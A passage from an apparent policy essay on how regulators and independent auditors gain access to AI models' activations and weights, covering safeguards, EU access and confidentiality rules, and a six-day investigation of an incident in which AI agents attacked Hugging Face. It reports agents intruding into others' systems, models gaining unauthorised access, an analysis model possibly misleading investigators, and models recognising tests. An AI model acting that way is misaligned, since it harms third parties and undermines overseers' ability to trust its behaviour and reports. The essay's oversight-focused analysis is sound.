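All of these inputs are hard to estimate. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate the loss from a leak, and requesters have an incentive to exaggerate what they would learn from access. The record of audits is also too short to show how often material leaks. Gelbach and Kobayashi (2016), in *The Law and Economics of Proportionality in Discovery*, emphasise that weighing costs against benefits in litigation requires "unavoidably normative judgments" as well as facts that are hard to establish. Someone has to judge how much a wrongly rejected job application matters compared with a lost trade secret, because no experiment can settle it.

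A regulator cannot copy the lie detectors' scores from the study by Goyal and colleagues straight into the column for correct findings, because the scores concern individual replies and the regulator has to reach a conclusion about the whole model. Estimates for kinds of lies that the detectors were not trained on would also need a wide range.

Posner, himself a judge, did not want judges or juries to be taught the mathematics he used, because he thought the instruction would cause endless confusion. He thought the mathematics was valuable for helping people think about the rules of evidence. The net-benefit rule is best used in the same way, to find out which assumptions a decision depends on.

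It helps to calculate what *The Green Book 2026* calls a switching value, the value at which an input changes the answer. In the deception case, the sample of activations remains better than more replies as long as a wrong finding would cost more than $9 million. The table assumes $500 million, so the two sides could disagree widely about this figure without changing the result. In the bias case, the assumed cost of an error is $20 million, and activations would become worthwhile above $50 million. These figures are close enough for the disagreement to matter, so the decision-maker should ask for better evidence.

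The deception case depends on the activations being informative. They have to add only about a fifth of a percentage point to be worth their risk, but if they add nothing, they aren't worth any risk, however costly an error would be. This is another reason to start with a small sample, which The Sedona Conference's principles also recommend. The principles also call for judges to consider non-monetary factors.

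Regulators could improve their estimates over time. *The Green Book 2026* requires officials to correct for their tendency to expect too much from a project, ideally using the errors in their own past forecasts. An access regulator could record how much each side expected a disclosure to reveal, compare this with what investigators learned, and discount the next estimate accordingly. The regulator would need many cases before this record became informative.

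Past cases will help least with copies of the weights, because a catastrophic leak could happen without any precedent. An average also treats a 2% chance of losing $5 billion as equal to a certain loss of $100 million, but many people would reasonably pay more than that to avoid an irreversible disaster. Lawmakers could therefore set a maximum acceptable chance of a leak for weights, and forbid any copy that exceeds it even when the calculation favours copying. Judges who dislike open-ended balancing, as in Chen's case, might accept a fixed limit more easily than a new estimate in every dispute.

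## Setting safeguards, settling disputes and enforcing the decision

Someone who decides that a regulator may examine a model's activations must also decide where the work happens, who can watch and what the regulator may take away. OpenAI had to settle these points in July 2026, when it let three outsiders investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. The investigators described their terms in unusual detail, so we can ask which of OpenAI's limits a neutral decision-maker would have accepted.

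### What each safeguard prevents and costs

Developers have good reason to worry about the security of auditors' computers. METR's *Update on Security at METR* (2026) reports that in March attackers stole one of its keys for querying public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

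| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted experts under contract | Careless handling and conflicts of interest | Time for checks; fewer eligible experts | Experts remember what they have read |
| A room at the developer's offices | Copying of weights; theft from the auditor's computers | Travel, supervision and staff time | The developer can watch the auditor work |
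| Remote sessions without export | Bulk copying | The developer must build and run the system | Notes and photographs of the screen; the developer can log every query |
| Secure hardware | Either side reading the other's material | Specialised engineering | Flaws in the hardware; few demonstrated uses |
| Cryptographic proof about a hidden model | False reports of a test result | Heavy computation | Anything outside the agreed calculation |
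| Confidentiality ring | Documents reaching rivals | Fees for outside lawyers and experts | The client cannot read the evidence |

Casper and colleagues point out that an on-site room gives an auditor more freedom than a remote session and makes the model harder to leak or reconstruct. They think legal duties could reduce the risk of a leak to about the level a developer accepts from its own employees. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) called on-site work preferred but "currently unfeasible". OpenAI and Anthropic have since hosted outside evaluators, so it is feasible for a few people at a time, though hosting teams from a dozen regulators at once could be much harder.

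Remote sessions would be easier to offer to many auditors, but setting up safeguards takes staff away from other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that shared standards would at least shorten the negotiations. Brundage and colleagues propose lending auditors monitored company devices, which would keep the developer's files off the auditors' own machines. Hurel and colleagues recommend making login details expire automatically and searching for dormant evaluator accounts, which a thief could use long after the audit has ended.

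Secure hardware could in principle protect both the developer and the auditor. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program on data that even the machine's owner cannot read. The developer would load the weights, the auditor would load its tests, and both would receive only the agreed result. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a cryptographic method, could let a developer prove that a model produced a stated score without revealing the model.

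These methods are much less mature than locked rooms. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a 2024 demonstration with enclaves that could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. There still seems to be no public demonstration on a leading company's model, and therefore no reliable cost estimate. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), such a system should be easy for the developer to set up, reveal nothing about the model to the auditor, reveal nothing about the audit to the developer, and leave the developer's security intact. A developer that offers such a system as a substitute for on-site access should have to demonstrate that it works.

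### Protecting the auditor's tests

Most of these safeguards mainly protect the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that auditors have secrets too, chiefly their test questions and methods. Even without seeing the questions, a developer that knew how the auditor scored the answers could raise its score without fixing the problem. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars used clues such as the steering wheel's position to recognise an official emissions test.

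They define the problem with sets. *P_M* is the information the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R_E* is the information the evaluator needs from the owner. If the two overlap, there is a privacy problem. If the evaluator's private information, *P_E*, also overlaps with *R_M*, the information the owner needs from the evaluator, the problem is mutual. A developer has no obvious need to know the test questions, but it needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator work, which could reveal the questions.

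An evaluator who works through a developer's API has to trust the developer not to record the questions. Some developers promise certain customers to retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could check that a developer keeps it. On-site work has the same weakness if the tests run on the developer's machines.

Auditors who keep their methods secret lose some of the developer's help, and the developer usually knows best how to test its own model. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can help by telling the auditor more about the model. The auditor may waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows, but they think the independence may well justify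 this. Their answer is good when an auditor suspects manipulation, but weaker when the auditor has only a few weeks and no reason to distrust the developer.

Their least technical remedy is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. When the European Commission orders a developer to turn off logging for an evaluation, an intermediary could keep a sealed log and open it only if someone suspected a leak. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary.

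### The EU's rules on experts and files

The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lets officials demand access to weights and also covers the outside experts who may do the work. Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It must also assess the expert's information security. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. The developer may object to an expert, and the Commission decides whether to uphold the objection.

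A recent contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. Some of the most experienced evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have worked inside the companies the Commission might investigate, and excluding them all would leave few people who know how such an evaluation works.

Article 8 applies once the Commission has sent a developer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The developer can ask to see the Commission's file, which may contain other companies' secrets. The developer itself receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with the secrets removed. A confidentiality ring of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the evidence unredacted, but not the Commission's internal papers. Members may not share what they read or use it for any other purpose. If a member takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation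 or in the following three years, the member and the developer must inform the Commission.

Even members of the confidentiality ring may not see everything, because an exception lets the Commission weigh the harm to a supplier against the accused developer's right to be heard. The Commission counts only the harm that would remain under the ring's rules, much as Judge Schwartz did when deciding whether Coca-Cola had to disclose its formula.

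This balancing test governs only disclosure from the Commission's file. It does not limit what the Commission may demand for its own evaluation, so a developer cannot use it to withhold its weights from officials.

Article 9 requires companies to justify their secrecy claims. The Commission can require them to give a reason for each document or part of a document, and to supply a redacted version with a short description of what was removed. If a company does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential. When the Commission rejects a claim and plans to disclose the information, the owner has one week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before releasing the information.

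Courts can set up confidentiality rings without a specific rule like Article 8. Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* cites RegioJet (C-57/21), a competition law case in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that national courts may use these rings to protect evidence even where an EU directive does not mention them. A national court could probably apply the same reasoning to a dispute over an AI system.

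### Six days at OpenAI

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what access they had under an agreement with OpenAI, without any legal power to demand it. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which came from OpenAI. The questions covered matters such as which models had taken part, what instructions the models had received and how they had reasoned.

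OpenAI first planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, which it said were unredacted, and a large collection of the agents' messages. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits to analyse the material with OpenAI's models.

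OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided 1,196 roughly overlapping transcripts from a broader search. The investigators checked whether the collection was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript each came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other auditors should copy this check, because it tests a developer's selection without requiring access to everything.

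The investigators could not collect data directly from OpenAI's systems or query the main model, which the company said was also unavailable to its own researchers. They studied almost nothing outside the week of 7 to 13 July. The agreement ruled out examining how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how well the company had investigated the incident itself.

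OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. The investigators could describe the general terms of their access. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One redaction they noted concerned how the main model had been trained and used.

Wijk and colleagues nevertheless thanked OpenAI's staff for their openness during a busy period and called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. They may have wanted to be invited back, but they published a long account of what they could not check. Their access also produced information that OpenAI had not volunteered. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report left out the specific prompt it gave the agents, while the investigators at least summarised the instructions.

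Critics thought the terms were much too narrow. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, asked why the investigators had so little time and no access to the main model, and called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, thought OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the task to investigating a plane crash in a few days after someone had destroyed the wreckage.

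### Which limits a neutral decision-maker would have upheld

The time limit is the hardest to defend. Each return visit substantially deepened the investigators' understanding and led them to revise their report, which is strong evidence that two days were too few and suggests that a fourth visit might have been useful. More time would have taken more of the staff's attention, but it would hardly have increased the risk of a leak, because the investigators were already working at OpenAI's offices.

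The limit on dates would probably have failed too. OpenAI had publicly described related activity in training from May onward, and a compromise of its own systems that continued after 13 July. Records from those periods were relevant to understanding the incident and similar in kind to what OpenAI had already shared. The company might reasonably have delayed sharing some of them while it repaired its systems.

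Fixing the questions in advance was sensible, since nobody can judge whether access is necessary without knowing its purpose. But a developer should not be able to veto a relevant question. According to The Decoder, METR's own outline for such an investigation includes the question of which safeguards were active. The investigators could have studied how well those safeguards worked partly from ordinary security records. Investigating how the behaviour arose in training would have exposed more valuable secrets, so it would have needed a separate justification.

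OpenAI had a better case for refusing to let the investigators query the main model. Its own researchers could not use the model either, so Apollo's parity rule would not have helped the investigators. The seven questions were mostly about what had happened, which the transcripts could show. The agreement did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A decision-maker who allowed that question might have had to order supervised tests of the model on an isolated system, because the existing transcripts could not answer it.

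Redacting details of the model's training from the public report was probably justified, provided readers knew something was missing, but a power to block the whole report probably was not. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had such a power over their review, although Anthropic neither used it nor redacted anything. The terms had improved by November. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had the right to tell readers whether any finding depended significantly on what Anthropic had redacted.

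A neutral decision-maker should also have considered the investigators' tools. The investigators had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. They found that it made errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigators should be able to check such work with another company's model. A freely downloadable model could run inside the secure room without sending OpenAI's records to a competitor.

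### Who decides, and how quickly

OpenAI could make the final decision on these terms because the investigation was voluntary, whereas the Commission makes the final decision on its own demands unless a court overrules it. In competition cases, the Commission has hearing officers, who are separate from the investigating team and settle disputes over confidential documents. The Regulation creates no such role for AI. Letting a hearing officer rule on contested demands for activations or weights would be a fairly small change, and it would stop investigators from approving their own requests. An auditor without legal powers could name an arbitrator in its contract.

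The decision-maker can read a disputed document privately, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case, but nobody can settle a dispute over activations by reading them. A neutral expert could instead run a small trial on the developer's computers and report only whether the activations helped answer the question. Gauci recommends independent assessors with security clearance, and secure facilities funded by an industry levy.

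Gauci also proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality. If they failed, the regulator would automatically see the material in a secure environment. Automatic access is a good remedy for delay, but 30 days is more than a quarter of the usual gap between major model releases. The Regulation allows less time for narrower steps, such as a week to object to disclosure. It gives a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. The Commission sets the deadline for access to a model in each case. A reasonable timetable for a contested request might be one week for objections and two for a ruling, with undisputed access starting at once.

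A developer can challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts, but the decision normally stays in force unless a judge suspends it. Supervised inspection can reasonably go ahead in the meantime, but copying the weights should wait until the court has ruled.

### Keeping the evidence

An investigator may need a model version that the developer has since replaced. Keeping the weights may not be enough, because the investigator may also need the software, settings and instructions the developer used to run them. The Regulation contains no explicit duty to preserve old versions. Lawmakers could add one that takes effect automatically after a serious incident, before anyone decides who may see the material. A developer that considers the model dangerous could keep it encrypted and switched off.

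Kahn asked why OpenAI had not preserved about 10% of the agents' logs. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity and attribute the gap partly to technical resets. The duty to preserve logs therefore has to begin early, although the gap does not prove that OpenAI discarded evidence.

Gathering records for outsiders can also help the developer, and any estimate of the burden of access should count that benefit. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

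Auditors also need to preserve their own work, as the newspapers learned from OpenAI's sandbox, and to know which version of a model they tested. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier, so that auditors could check whether customers were using the version they had tested, without learning how it was built.

### When a developer still refuses

The AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer that does not give it access to a model for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer would gain little by waiting, because the Commission has five years to impose a fine and each new request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit that is normally ten years.

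A fine could still cost the developer less than the harm it fears from disclosure. In urgent cases, the Commission can take the stronger measure of keeping a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. A developer's refusal to give access might provide that evidence but would not by itself establish the risk.

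An adverse inference can make a refusal less useful to the developer. Article 9 has a similar rule that lets the Commission treat a poorly justified secret as non-confidential, but it affects only who may see the information. The Regulation has no such rule for deciding whether the developer broke the law.

If lawmakers allowed regulators to draw an adverse inference from a refusal, the inference should be limited to what the missing evidence would have helped show. Suppose a developer refuses to provide activations that would help show whether its model recognises tests. The regulator could assume that the model does recognise them and give its good test results little weight, but should not conclude that the model is dangerous in other respects. The inference should also apply only if a neutral decision-maker has approved the request and the developer could have complied. It should not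 apply to a company that deleted an old model before it had any duty to keep it.

For a regulator, an inference is a poor substitute for the evidence. Judge Schwartz could decide a contract dispute by assuming that two colas were nearly identical. But a regulator that assumes a model recognises tests still doesn't know what the model does outside them, or how to fix it. The regulator may therefore have to restrict the model until the developer provides access.

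### Signs that access has failed

An order can look generous and still not let the auditor answer its question. The decision-maker should reopen the terms if:

- the auditor spends most of its time waiting for accounts, data or computing power
- the developer chooses all the samples, and the auditor cannot check what is missing
- each extra day or dataset substantially changes the auditor's conclusions
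- the auditor cannot tell readers what the developer refused or redacted
- the model improves on the auditor's exact questions but not on similar new ones
- the version under investigation, or the logs needed to understand it, no longer exist
- the final report answers only questions that the developer was willing to accept
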